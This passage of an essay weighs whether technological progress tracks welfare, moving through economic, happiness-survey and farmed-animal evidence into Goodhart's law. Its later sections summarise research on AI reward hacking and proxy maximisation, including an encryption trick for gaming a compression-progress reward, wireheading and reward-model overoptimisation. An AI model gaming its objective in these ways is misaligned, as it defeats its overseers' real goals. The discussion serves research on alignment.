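| Measure of technology | Year | Countries | Population density | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 1500 | 31 | +1.34% | +0.16% |
| Years since farming began | 1000 | 26 | +0.83% | +0.07% |
| Years since farming began | 1 | 29 | +1.01% | +0.11% |
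| Index of techniques | 1000 | 26 | +12.8% | +0.06% |
| Index of techniques | 1 | 29 | +7.5% | +0.68% |

All the effects on density are statistically significant, and none of the effects on income is. To check that farming caused the higher density, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could have domesticated. Having more of these species would have led to earlier farming, but should not have affected density thousands of years later in any other way. This check gave a larger estimate of the effect on density. There were too few income figures to run the same check on income.

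With so few countries, the test could also have missed a modest gain. The estimate of 0.68% for the year 1 is so imprecise that the true effect could be slightly negative or more than 1.5%.

The data are doubtful. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the test would be circular if he had filled gaps by assuming everyone lived near subsistence. Ashraf and Galor reply that his figures vary a good deal between countries and over time. They also gave less weight to countries that share the same figure, and the effects on income remained small. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, describes the population figures for years before 1500 as little more than guesses for most countries.

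If the result is right, pre-industrial technology produced many more people at about the same standard of living. That would be a large improvement in total welfare, provided those lives were worth living, but almost no change in average welfare. On a suffering-focused view it was probably a change for the worse, because more people had toothaches and more children died. Hanson's scenario of uploaded minds living at subsistence, which did not trouble davidad, involves the same mechanism, except that the population grows by copying instead of childbirth.

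Income per person has grown about tenfold in the past two centuries. Output began to grow faster than population, and then families in one country after another chose to have fewer children. If parents had kept having more children as they grew richer, as the Malthusian model assumes, technology alone would not have produced this growth in income per person.

### Income and happiness

Surveys of happiness became common only after the Second World War, so they cover a small part of this growth. They let researchers compare happiness with income, or with gross domestic product (GDP) per person, rather than with technology. Income is a rough stand-in for technology, since a country can get rich by selling oil.

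The longest-running dispute about these surveys began in 1974 with the economist Richard Easterlin. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) describes the paradox named after him: richer people and countries report more happiness at any given time, but happiness does not rise over time in line with income. His first evidence about change over time came only from the United States.

The most common explanation is that people compare themselves with others. If you get a pay rise and your neighbours don't, you feel better off, but if everyone gets one, nobody has moved ahead. People also get used to what they have. O'Connor adds in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2026) that growth can bring pollution, congestion and a loss of trust, which cancel some of its benefits. Some economists think these losses also drive growth, because unhappy people work and buy more to make up for what they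 have lost.

Tur-Sinai (2020), in *Technological Progress and Well-Being*, argues that patents reward whatever sells, and that an invention can be in strong demand without adding much to well-being. For example, people may buy a new phone mainly because their friends have one.

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers published the best-known reply in 2008, using several international datasets. According to *Economic growth doesn't make us happier*, an article in the magazine Aporia, they found that income and well-being were linked about as strongly across countries and over time as among individuals within a country. These results imply that there is no paradox.

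In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin answered that his critics had mixed short-term swings with long-term trends. Happiness usually falls in a recession and recovers with the economy. If a country's surveys begin in a slump and end in a boom, income and happiness will both seem to have grown, even if happiness has only returned to its earlier level. In several formerly communist countries, for instance, the surveys began after the economy had collapsed. O'Connor therefore recommends comparing trends over at least ten years, preferably over a full cycle of boom and slump.

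Using this method, O'Connor reports no significant relationship between economic growth and happiness in data covering up to 123 countries. Income per person in Nigeria more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. Satisfaction stagnated in India during rapid growth and rose only modestly in Brazil while income more than doubled. Even by the largest estimate from these data, he says, a country's annual growth rate would have to be one percentage point higher for about a century to raise happiness by one point.

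The effect is slow mainly because growth of 1% a year is slow. After a century of such growth, income would be about 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been, and one point on a ten-point scale is a large gain for a whole country. Such an effect would matter to someone interested in the very long run if it were real. The dispute is about whether it is, because the estimates vary too much to rule out zero.

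In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) compared income with how people rated their lives, using Gallup World Poll data from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. The poll asks people to rate their lives from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best. Among poor countries, higher income went with higher scores, both between countries and over time. Among rich countries, income made no significant difference after the researchers allowed for social conditions such as health and social support. Results for middle-income countries were mixed.

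O'Connor would object that a decade of yearly figures mostly shows short-term changes. Adjusting for health is also a problem when testing davidad's claim. Better health is one of technology's main benefits, so comparing equally healthy countries leaves out much of what technology contributes.

All of these studies assume that rating your life a 7 means the same thing from one decade to the next. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) doubt this. Someone who gave their life a 7 in 1955 might have had an outside toilet and relatives with polio. People with better lives today may expect more before they give the same score.

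Prati and Senik's correction uses surveys that asked people to rate both their past and present lives. Suppose people rate their lives at 6 in one survey and at 6 again ten years later, but in the later survey they rate their lives ten years earlier at 5. They now give a 5 to the life they once gave a 6, so the scale seems to have shifted by a point, and their present lives would be a 7 on the original scale. If the scale has stretched instead, the correction uses a ratio and gives 6 × 6/5, or 7.2. Prati and Senik treat shifting and stretching as two extreme cases, and include a term to correct for errors of memory.

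When they applied the correction to archival data from the United States, they found that well-being had risen substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, about as much as income, health and education. If they are right, davidad did not need to explain away the later twentieth century as a dark age. But the correction relies on people's memories. People who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it felt, which would look the same as a change in the scale.

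### High satisfaction on low incomes

People with very little modern technology can also report being highly satisfied. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries. Most of them lived by farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and many identified as Indigenous. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Site averages ranged from 5.1 to 8.6, and four were above 8. In the Gallup World Poll, only countries with a GDP per person above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

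Cash income was irregular at these sites, so the researchers estimated wealth by pricing goods that families had bought, such as machetes, fishing nets, mobile phones, refrigerators and motorbikes. This is closer to a measure of household technology than GDP is. Here are the results for some of the sites:

| Site | Value of goods per person | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers, western Guatemala | $560 | 8.6 |
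| River communities, Juruá, Brazil | $232 | 8.4 |
| Tibetans, Shangri-la, China | $3,149 | 7.9 |
| Tsimane', Bolivia | $141 | 6.3 |
| Fishing communities, Mafia Island, Tanzania | $117 | 5.5 |
| Mongolians, Ordos Desert, China | $4,376 | 5.3 |
| Farmers, Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | $4 | 5.1 |

Better-equipped households tended to be more satisfied, but differences in wealth explained only about 5% of the variation in satisfaction between people. Taking account of which village each person lived in raised this to 35%. The village mattered much more than household wealth, and Galbraith and colleagues suggest that social support, trust and contact with nature could explain why.

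Other researchers have also found contentment in societies with little money. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, which compares Tanzanian foragers with people in Poland, cites earlier reports of high satisfaction among the Inuit, the Amish and the Maasai. The most traditional Maasai group was the most satisfied with life. But *Happy just because* found that satisfaction in three Indigenous societies was only slightly above neutral.

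Comparing these scores with national ones is risky because the survey questions differ. Galbraith and colleagues asked people about their satisfaction, whereas Gallup asks them to place their lives on a ladder, which may make them think more about wealth and status. The World Values Survey also measures satisfaction, and its latest round gives averages about one point higher than Gallup's for the same countries. That round shows no significant link between a country's income and its satisfaction. Whether richer countries appear happier therefore depends partly on the wording of the question.

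Culture affects the answers too. In some places people may think it rude or unlucky to complain to a visitor, and a scale from 0 to 10 may mean little to someone who seldom rates things with numbers. Galbraith and colleagues found no significant difference between sites where interviewers explained the scale with a drawn line and sites where they did not, but with only 19 sites they could have missed a fairly large difference.

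A bigger limitation is that only survivors can be interviewed. A mother who has lost two children may still rate her life an 8, and the average doesn't count the children's lives. The interviewers also spoke only to heads of households. The scores are good evidence that adults can be content without much technology, but they cannot show that a society without modern medicine contains little suffering. They also don't show how prehistoric foragers felt, since many people at these sites farm and some own phones.

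### Counting the animals

Technological progress looks very different if we count the welfare of animals. In 1925, an American chicken raised for meat took about 16 weeks to reach just over a kilogram. It now takes less than seven weeks to reach nearly three kilograms. Selective breeding, vitamins in the feed, antibiotics and automated sheds made this possible, and they let a farmer keep tens of thousands of birds in one building. Many of the birds grow too fast for their legs to support them and become lame.

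Animal farming was much smaller a century ago than it is today, although nobody kept a reliable worldwide count of the animals. American farmers produced 34 million meat chickens in 1934 and now produce more than 9 billion a year. Worldwide, people killed about 8 billion land animals for food in 1961 and now kill more than 80 billion a year, mostly chickens. The human population has not quite tripled over the same period.

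Fish farming has grown even faster. It produced less than a million tonnes of animals in 1950 and now produces more than 90 million, including shellfish. Farms report weight rather than numbers, so estimates of how many fish they kill each year range from under 80 billion to over 170 billion.

Technology has spared some animals a life of hauling. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920, before tractors and lorries replaced most of them. But the number of animals spared this way is tiny compared with the number of chickens and fish that farmers now raise.

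To estimate whether the world's welfare has risen overall, somebody has to choose values for several things that nobody can measure. Suppose that the world's 8 billion people have an average welfare of +2, where zero is neutral. Suppose that about 27 billion chickens and 100 billion farmed fish are alive at any time, with an average welfare of −2 on their own scale. We then need a weight for how much an animal's welfare counts compared with a person's. The totals below are in billions:

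| Weight of a chicken | Weight of a fish | People | Chickens | Fish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +16 | 0 | 0 | +16 |
| 0.1 | 0 | +16 | −5.4 | 0 | +10.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | +16 | −5.4 | −20 | −9.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +16 | −27 | 0 | −11 |

The welfare levels are invented, but the example shows that small changes in the weight given to animals can change the sign of the total. If fish feel nothing and a chicken counts for a tenth of a person, the total is comfortably positive. It becomes negative if fish also count for a tenth, or if chickens count for half and fish for nothing. Someone who thinks most farmed animals have lives worth living would get a positive total in every row and see more farming as an improvement.

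Scientists can narrow down some of these values, for example by studying whether fish will give up food to avoid an injury. The weights are harder to estimate, because comparing a chicken's pain with a person's is even harder than comparing Ana's with Ben's. Wild animals add more uncertainty, because farming has replaced the habitat of huge numbers of them, and whether that is good or bad depends on whether their lives contain more pleasure than pain.

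It is easier to tell how suffering has changed than whether total welfare is positive or negative. If chickens can suffer, suffering on farms has almost certainly grown since 1961, because there are about ten times as many animals and a larger share of them live in crowded sheds. On a suffering-focused view, human gains may not make up for this. Industrial farming could not exist on this scale without modern technology, so technology has helped cause this increase in suffering.

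### Europe and Africa

The comparison davidad makes between Europe and Africa is weak evidence even for humans, because the two continents differ in many ways besides technology. European countries are richer on average and tend to have less corrupt governments, more schooling and stronger protection for people who lose their jobs. Any of these could explain a difference in suffering.

O'Connor describes Easterlin's view that the first countries to industrialise, in north-western Europe, already tended to have strong institutions and good education. More than a century later, they were also the first to introduce policies that protected workers and supported people in need. Happiness could therefore have spread in the same geographical pattern as industry without depending on economic growth.

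Europeans also used their technology against Africans. Ships and guns helped them carry more than 12 million Africans into slavery across the Atlantic. In the nineteenth century, steamboats, quinine and machine guns helped Europeans conquer most of Africa. Some of the difference between the two continents that davidad attributed to a lack of technology in Africa may therefore come from how Europeans used theirs.

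Another difficulty is that comparisons between regions can apparently show a wide gap in satisfaction that has little to do with advanced technology. Galbraith and colleagues' six sites in sub-Saharan Africa had average satisfaction scores between 5.1 and 5.8, while five of their six Latin American sites scored 8 or more. The Latin American households generally owned more goods, but all of these communities had far less technology than Europe.

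Following child deaths over time is more informative. In 1900, more than one in five British children died before the age of five, when Britain was one of the richest countries in the world. In sub-Saharan Africa today, about one in fifteen do, although people there are poorer on average than the British were then. Higher incomes cannot explain this difference, but vaccines, antibiotics, insecticide-treated bed nets and a mixture of salt, sugar and water for diarrhoea explain much of it. This supports O'Connor's point that life expectancy rose as medical and sanitary technology spread, without depending directly on GDP.

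It also supports part of davidad's claim, since technology can reduce suffering even where much else has gone badly. But several of the techniques that saved the most children are cheap and fairly simple. How much they help depends on whether they reach people, which is different from how sophisticated a civilisation's best technology is.

The evidence for davidad's claim is strongest for humans since the mid-nineteenth century, if we measure physical pain, infectious disease or child deaths. Surveys of life satisfaction support it less firmly, and more for poor countries than for rich ones. There is little sign of it in the roughly ten thousand years between the first farms and the first factories, and the evidence on farmed animals over the past sixty years counts against it. Even if we leave animals out, the period that clearly fits the claim makes up about 2% of the time since farming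 began.

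## What happens when the measure itself is maximised?

Since the mid-nineteenth century, better technology has coincided with less pain and fewer early deaths for most people. But hardly anyone in that time tried to make technology as advanced as possible regardless of the consequences. Inventors wanted to sell things, doctors wanted to cure patients, and governments wanted to win wars. If people or machines began to choose futures by their technology alone, better technology might no longer coincide with greater welfare.

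### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart noted that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

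The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional Goodhart. A high score on an imperfect proxy is usually partly due to error, so selecting the highest score also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person at the trials is probably not the best player.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed its link with the goal. A relationship can change outside that range, as the one between wind speed and height does above the layer of air nearest the ground. No society of uploaded minds has existed, so there is little historical evidence about whether more technology would make their lives better.

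Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody raises a proxy without changing what made it correlate with the goal. A teacher who rewrites pupils' grades, for example, raises the grades without teaching the pupils anything. Suppose good government gave Europe both its technology and its lower levels of hardship. A civilisation that neglected good government to pursue technology could then end up with more technology and more hardship.

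In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure to serve their own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Similarly, a government that measured technology by counting patents, and paid firms for each one, would get a lot of trivial patents.

People can still use technology as an indicator when they are pursuing something else. A doctor can learn a lot from a patient's temperature, but would learn nothing from the reading if someone had heated the thermometer to raise it.

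### Choosing the most advanced of 1,000 futures

Regressional Goodhart can be fairly harmless. Suppose we score possible futures for technology and welfare, and scale both sets of scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If the scores are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.5, then expected welfare rises by half a point with each extra point of technology.

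If we choose the most technological of n futures, we need to know how high its score is likely to be. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for this:

expected highest score ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

With 1,000 futures to choose from, the expected technology score of the chosen future is about 3.24, so its expected welfare is 0.5 × 3.24, or 1.62. That is half the 3.24 we would expect if we could choose by welfare directly, but there is only about a 3% chance that the chosen future has below-average welfare. With a million futures, the expected technology score rises to 4.87 and expected welfare to 2.43.

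The correlation between technology and welfare weakens as selection gets stricter. Among the top one in a thousand futures by technology, it is about 0.15, because these futures are all very advanced and differ mainly in other ways. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this "benign" because the goal keeps rising even though the proxy becomes less informative. They prove this result for normal distributions in which the goal varies more than the error. That condition fails here if the error is independent of welfare, because a correlation of 0.5 then means the error has three times the variance of welfare. The result still holds, though, because expected welfare rises linearly with technology at every score.

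### A perfect record that fails

The straight line is the doubtful assumption. Suppose that a society divides its budget between technology, x, and care, y, which includes raising children, looking after the sick and keeping the peace. Welfare depends on both:

welfare = √(x × y)

When the budget is 100 and the society splits it evenly, welfare is √(50 × 50), or 50. Later the budget grows to 200, the society splits it evenly again, and welfare is 100. Technology has doubled from 50 to 100 and so has welfare, so technology has a perfect record as a measure of welfare. A planner who trusts this record now moves more and more of the 200 into technology:

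| Technology | Care | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 80 | 98 |
| 150 | 50 | 87 |
| 190 | 10 | 44 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the first 20 units costs only two points of welfare, which a survey could easily miss. Moving the last 10 costs 44 points.

The record was perfect because technology and care had always grown together, so it contained no evidence about technology without care. If welfare were x + y, the record would have looked just as good, with welfare rising from 100 to 200, but the planner could have put everything into technology without losing any welfare. To predict whether maximising technology will reduce welfare, we need to know whether technology can replace the other things that make lives go well, which we cannot learn from a historical correlation.

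### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, and a machine changes the world to raise a proxy score. The main assumptions are:

1. More of any attribute is always better for people, but uses up some of a limited resource.
2. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
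3. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and more of any of these always raises the score.
4. The machine keeps raising the score towards the highest possible level.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest level. The proof is that if one were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy. This is what happened to care when the planner put the whole budget into technology.

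An attribute's lowest level may be harmless, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the result is bad. Their condition is roughly that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. This usually holds when each extra unit of the same thing benefits people less than the last. Under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes welfare below any given level, as long as some attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough. If the condition fails, a machine can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without pushing welfare down in this way. The condition fails when welfare equals x + y, because technology can make up for any loss of care.

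How bad the outcome gets therefore depends on how low the attributes the proxy leaves out can go. In the example, care and welfare both stop at zero. But people can treat one another worse than neglect. If the proxy ignored cruelty, the final state could be much worse than an empty universe.

The theorem applies to any incomplete measure, including pleasure if people value anything else. It also assumes that the proxy never changes. In the same model, people can do better by regularly revising the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time, provided that the machine works slowly enough and does not waste resources. A civilisation could use technology as a rough guide for ten years and then reconsider, but not after handing control to machines with a fixed goal.

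*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that greater ability makes a fixed goal more dangerous. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal may rearrange the whole world. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe. To avoid this, its designers would need to give it an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A goal of maximum technology takes one sentence to state, so it would supply very little of that information. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

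### Mistaking a means for an end

Wei Dai suspected that davidad had mistaken a means to what he valued for something valuable in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight mistake of this kind can do a lot of damage.

In their example, an agent moves between three states. An ordinary state is worth 0 per step. A means state is worth −1 and leads to an end state worth a large amount, after which the agent returns to the ordinary state for a long time. The agent can also stay in the means state indefinitely.

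Suppose the end is worth 100 and each stay in the ordinary state lasts 1,000 steps on average. One full cycle earns 99 in about 1,002 steps, or roughly 0.1 per step. Now suppose the designer of the agent's reward gives the means 5 points per step, a twentieth of the value of the end. The agent gets the highest score by staying in the means state forever, which earns 5 points per step on the designer's scale but has a true value of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

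The means could be years of gruelling medical research, and the end could be a cure. A society that valued the research even slightly for its own sake might keep researching and never stop to use the cure. The proof covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and his co-authors expect similar failures wherever people can enjoy the end only rarely but can pursue the means indefinitely.

### Rare but enormous errors

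The choice among 1,000 futures also assumed bell curves, which make very large errors practically impossible. Many quantities instead have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Height roughly follows a bell curve, so if two strangers have an unusually large combined height, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers own a billion pounds between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

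A proxy score is the sum of the goal and an error. If the error has the heavier tail, an extremely high score is probably nearly all error. Suppose each future has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting an extra 100 points for technology through a fluke unrelated to welfare. There is a 63% chance that at least one of our 1,000 futures gets these points, and if so, we will choose one that did. This reduces the expected welfare gain from 1.62 to about 0.7.

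*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the goal returns to the average as the required score keeps rising, as if we had chosen at random. If the error has a light tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. The paper studies AI training in which one model learns to predict which answers people would prefer and another learns to produce answers that score highly. The scoring models it tested mostly seemed to have light tails, but nobody can run the same test on long-run futures.

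Maximising a proxy can also be worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes change with what they see. The proxy understated how quickly those tastes change, but its correlation with the user's real satisfaction was still 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the system, the best had a satisfaction score of 56,539, while the version that did best on the proxy had a satisfaction score of only 986.

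They also give a rough rule for errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, we should select no more narrowly than the top half of the options. Safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. At a correlation of 0.5 the rule allows no selection, although with bell curves the same correlation gave a gain of 1.62.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe a case in which the worst outcomes have the most extreme errors, so stricter selection makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit. This might apply to technology if ruthless civilisations were the most likely to make extreme technical progress. Majka and El-Mhamdi found another case in which the goal falls to its minimum and, surprisingly, falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so knowing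 how heavy the tail is isn't enough to predict how bad the result will be.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), however, selection remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. Technological sophistication could therefore still be a good guide if the few possible futures that are enormously better than the rest are also very advanced. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for one class of heavy-tailed scores, picking the best of a limited number of options avoids the severe form of the problem.

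A proxy with a known maximum error is also safe. If welfare estimates based on technology were never off by more than 5 points in any possible future, the most advanced future could be at most 10 points worse than the best one. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against confusing this with an error that is small in tested cases, since optimisation may lead to cases where the error is much larger. Technology has been tested as a proxy only in past cases, which don't establish a maximum error for all possible futures.

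### Maximising complexity

There are also easy ways to score highly on the measures of sophistication, such as wasting energy to raise power use, building rings of idle logic gates to raise integrated information, or running pointless computations to raise logical depth.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a subtler goal, compression progress. A learner stores its observations in as few bits as it can, and gets a reward whenever it finds a way to store the same observations in fewer. Coin tosses earn no reward because nobody can compress them, and a row of zeros soon stops earning any because the learner has already compressed it. The learner therefore does best by looking for patterns it can learn but has not yet noticed. Schmidhuber used this idea to explain curiosity, science and art.

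Compression progress is closer to the ordinary idea of an advancing civilisation than Kolmogorov complexity is, because it gives a large reward for a discovery such as the law of gravity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected that an agent could earn the reward by encrypting data and then revealing the keys. For example, a machine could encrypt a million zeros with a 256-bit key. To a learner without the key, the result looks like a million coin tosses and takes about a million bits to store. Once the machine reveals the key, the learner needs to store only the key and a short program, which saves nearly a million bits. The machine can then start again with a new key. A universe full of such machines would make compression progress extremely fast without discovering anything we would call science or art.

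A defender of the proposal could refuse to count data that the agent made for the purpose, but people also make puzzles, music and mathematical problems for one another, and we would want to count some of those. To separate them from encrypted zeros, someone would have to decide which discoveries are worth making, and compression progress was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Maximising pleasure

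Pleasure has a similar problem. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever hundreds of times an hour to send a current through certain parts of their own brains. In later experiments where rats had only a short time each day to choose between the lever and food, some chose the lever until they starved. The human or machine version of this is called wireheading.

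The rats may have wanted the current more than they enjoyed it, so wireheading might not produce much pleasure. An agent that maximised people's reported happiness could do so by training everyone to answer "10" whatever they felt. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, would call both outcomes failures.

Hedonists face a harder case when the pleasure is real. Some writers have imagined "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the available resources and to do nothing else. So far, anyone who wanted more pleasure in the world has had to improve the lives of people or animals, because nothing else could feel it. That may change if machines can feel pleasure too.

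Suppose, using invented numbers, that simulating a rich human life takes 1,000 units of computing power and produces 5 units of pleasure an hour. Repeating a single moment of delight, such as hearing "yes" to a marriage proposal, takes 1 unit of computing power and produces 1 unit of pleasure an hour. A million units of computing power would then produce 5,000 units of pleasure an hour if used to simulate lives, or a million if used to repeat the moment. Someone who cared only about total pleasure would choose the repeated moments, in which nobody remembers the engagement or goes on to marry.

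Friendship might also require too much computation. If each of 1,000 simulated people knew all the others, the computer would have to maintain nearly a million mental pictures that one person had of another, while 1,000 happy people who knew no one would need none. Whether the most pleasant possible future contained any friendships would depend on how much extra pleasure they gave for the computation they used.

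Pleasure may need a mind with memories, plans and a sense of time, in which case maximising it would produce something like happy lives after all. But this would not fully answer the objection. If you would reject a universe of repeated moments supposing they were possible, then pleasure is not all you care about, even if they are impossible. You could count pleasure only when it is part of a life, but you would then need to explain what the life adds.

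An agent whose only goal was to minimise suffering would have a reason to end all sentient life painlessly. People with suffering-focused views need not endorse this, because they can prioritise reducing suffering and still accept rules against killing.

### When the measure is the goal

A hedonist can accept all the facts about hedonium and still call it a good outcome. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, a universe full of hedonium contains far more of what matters than a universe of ordinary happy lives. We may recoil from it because we picture something cold and mechanical, but it would feel wonderful to whatever was experiencing it. Goodhart's law describes how a proxy can stop tracking a goal, so it is no objection to a hedonist who regards pleasure as the goal itself.

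Someone who values sophistication for its own sake can accept a universe of brilliant machines that feel nothing. Its lack of happiness is a failure only if sophistication was supposed to bring happiness. Goodhart's law therefore counts against davidad's claim that technology indicates lack of suffering, if anyone uses that indicator to choose futures, but not against valuing technological progress for its own sake. Whether that value is plausible depends on the arguments for treating complexity as an end.

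Both replies work only for what the person really values, not for a convenient measure of it. A hedonist who recoils from hedonium even after picturing how it would feel has a reason to doubt that pleasure is all that matters. Similarly, someone who says integrated information is good in itself should be glad to see the universe filled with rings of logic gates that never change. If they would rather have a civilisation that makes discoveries, then they value the discoveries, and integrated information was only a proxy.

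## Does technology settle how good the long-run future is?

Someone who wants a civilisation that makes discoveries has a good reason to want technology, because telescopes, computers and cheap energy help people make them. Technology helps with nearly every other goal too. A more productive economy would help both a composer who wants larger orchestras and a doctor who wants fewer migraines. People who disagree about what makes a future good can therefore often agree to promote technology.

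Technology also raises the maximum welfare people can reach. If they can still do everything they could before, a new technique only adds options, so the best future open to them can't get worse and may get much better.

### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much better it could get. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to have about 10¹³ stars. A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology might use the energy of each star to run computers that carry out 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain may take about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the number of minds the supercluster could run at once is

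10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century lasts about 3 billion seconds, so one second of delay means roughly 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom gives the figure as about 10²⁹.

He also makes a more cautious estimate that does not assume computers can support minds. If 10 billion biological people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and a second of delay would still mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

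Bostrom concludes from these numbers that utilitarians who want the largest total of welfare should care far more about safety than about speed, even though the numbers seem to make faster technological development more important than almost anything else. His reason is that humanity might never colonise space at all. Safety here means reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of some other disaster that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up colonisation by only years or decades. If the colonies would last a billion years, raising the chance that they ever exist by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of colonisation.

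People who care mainly about those who already exist, or who will exist whatever we do, may disagree. For them, extinction in 2003 would have been bad mostly because it would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom compares the scale of this loss to that of poverty and disease. But he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to benefit from space colonisation, perhaps because medicine learns to halt ageing. Faster progress would improve their chances, so someone with this view must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

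All of these calculations assume that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because most present lives seem worthwhile and a civilisation that could colonise the supercluster could probably provide at least fairly good conditions. But a civilisation that could provide good conditions may not do so, just as farmers could give chickens more room today and most do not. If the future lives were miserable, each second of delay would prevent 10 trillion of them.

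### Mature civilisations that go wrong

Bostrom considered such failures in a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defined technological maturity as economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A civilisation can fail to reach maturity by dying out or stagnating forever. It can also reach maturity and still waste nearly all its potential, which he called "flawed realisation". Some mature civilisations might never put their technology to good use, while others might start well but be organised in a way that makes decline inevitable.

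In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a society contains structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but no conscious beings. He compares it to a Disneyland without children.

Competition could produce a technologically advanced society without consciousness, even if nobody wanted it. Suppose a firm can hire either a whole uploaded mind or a set of specialised programs that do the same job more cheaply. Firms that use the programs will tend to outcompete the others. If consciousness depends on having a whole mind, it could gradually disappear while output kept rising.

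The empty Disneyland would be one of the best possible futures by davidad's standard, but by a hedonic standard it would be worth the same as a universe of bare rock. Other flawed civilisations would be much worse by the hedonic standard, such as one that ran vast numbers of minds that suffered while they worked.

Technology is useful for almost any goal, including bad ones. A tyrant who wants to watch every citizen also benefits from fast computers and cheap energy. A technologically mature civilisation can get most of what it wants, but to judge how good its future will be, we also need to know what it wants and whether anyone is in charge.

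### Reaching every stage sooner

Even if progress usually makes life better, reaching each stage earlier may not add anything in the long run. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. The height of the curve could represent happiness minus suffering, or it could include things like knowledge and art, as long as it makes sense to add up value over time.

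Suppose that a burst of effort puts every kind of progress permanently one year ahead of schedule. The whole curve moves one year to the left. If humanity still ends on the same date, we lose a year at the present level and gain one at the final level, so

change in total value ≈ (value in the final year − value this year) × years gained

If humanity's end also comes a year sooner, we lose a year at the present level and get nothing in return:

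change in total value ≈ −(value this year) × years gained

*On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a shorter version of the argument from the research organisation Forethought, compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. You reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer.

Here are the results of a one-year advance for some invented values:

| Value this year | Value in the final year | Change if the end date is fixed | Change if the end comes a year sooner |
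|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | +90 | −10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 10 | −100 | −110 | −10 |
| −10 | 100 | +110 | +10 |

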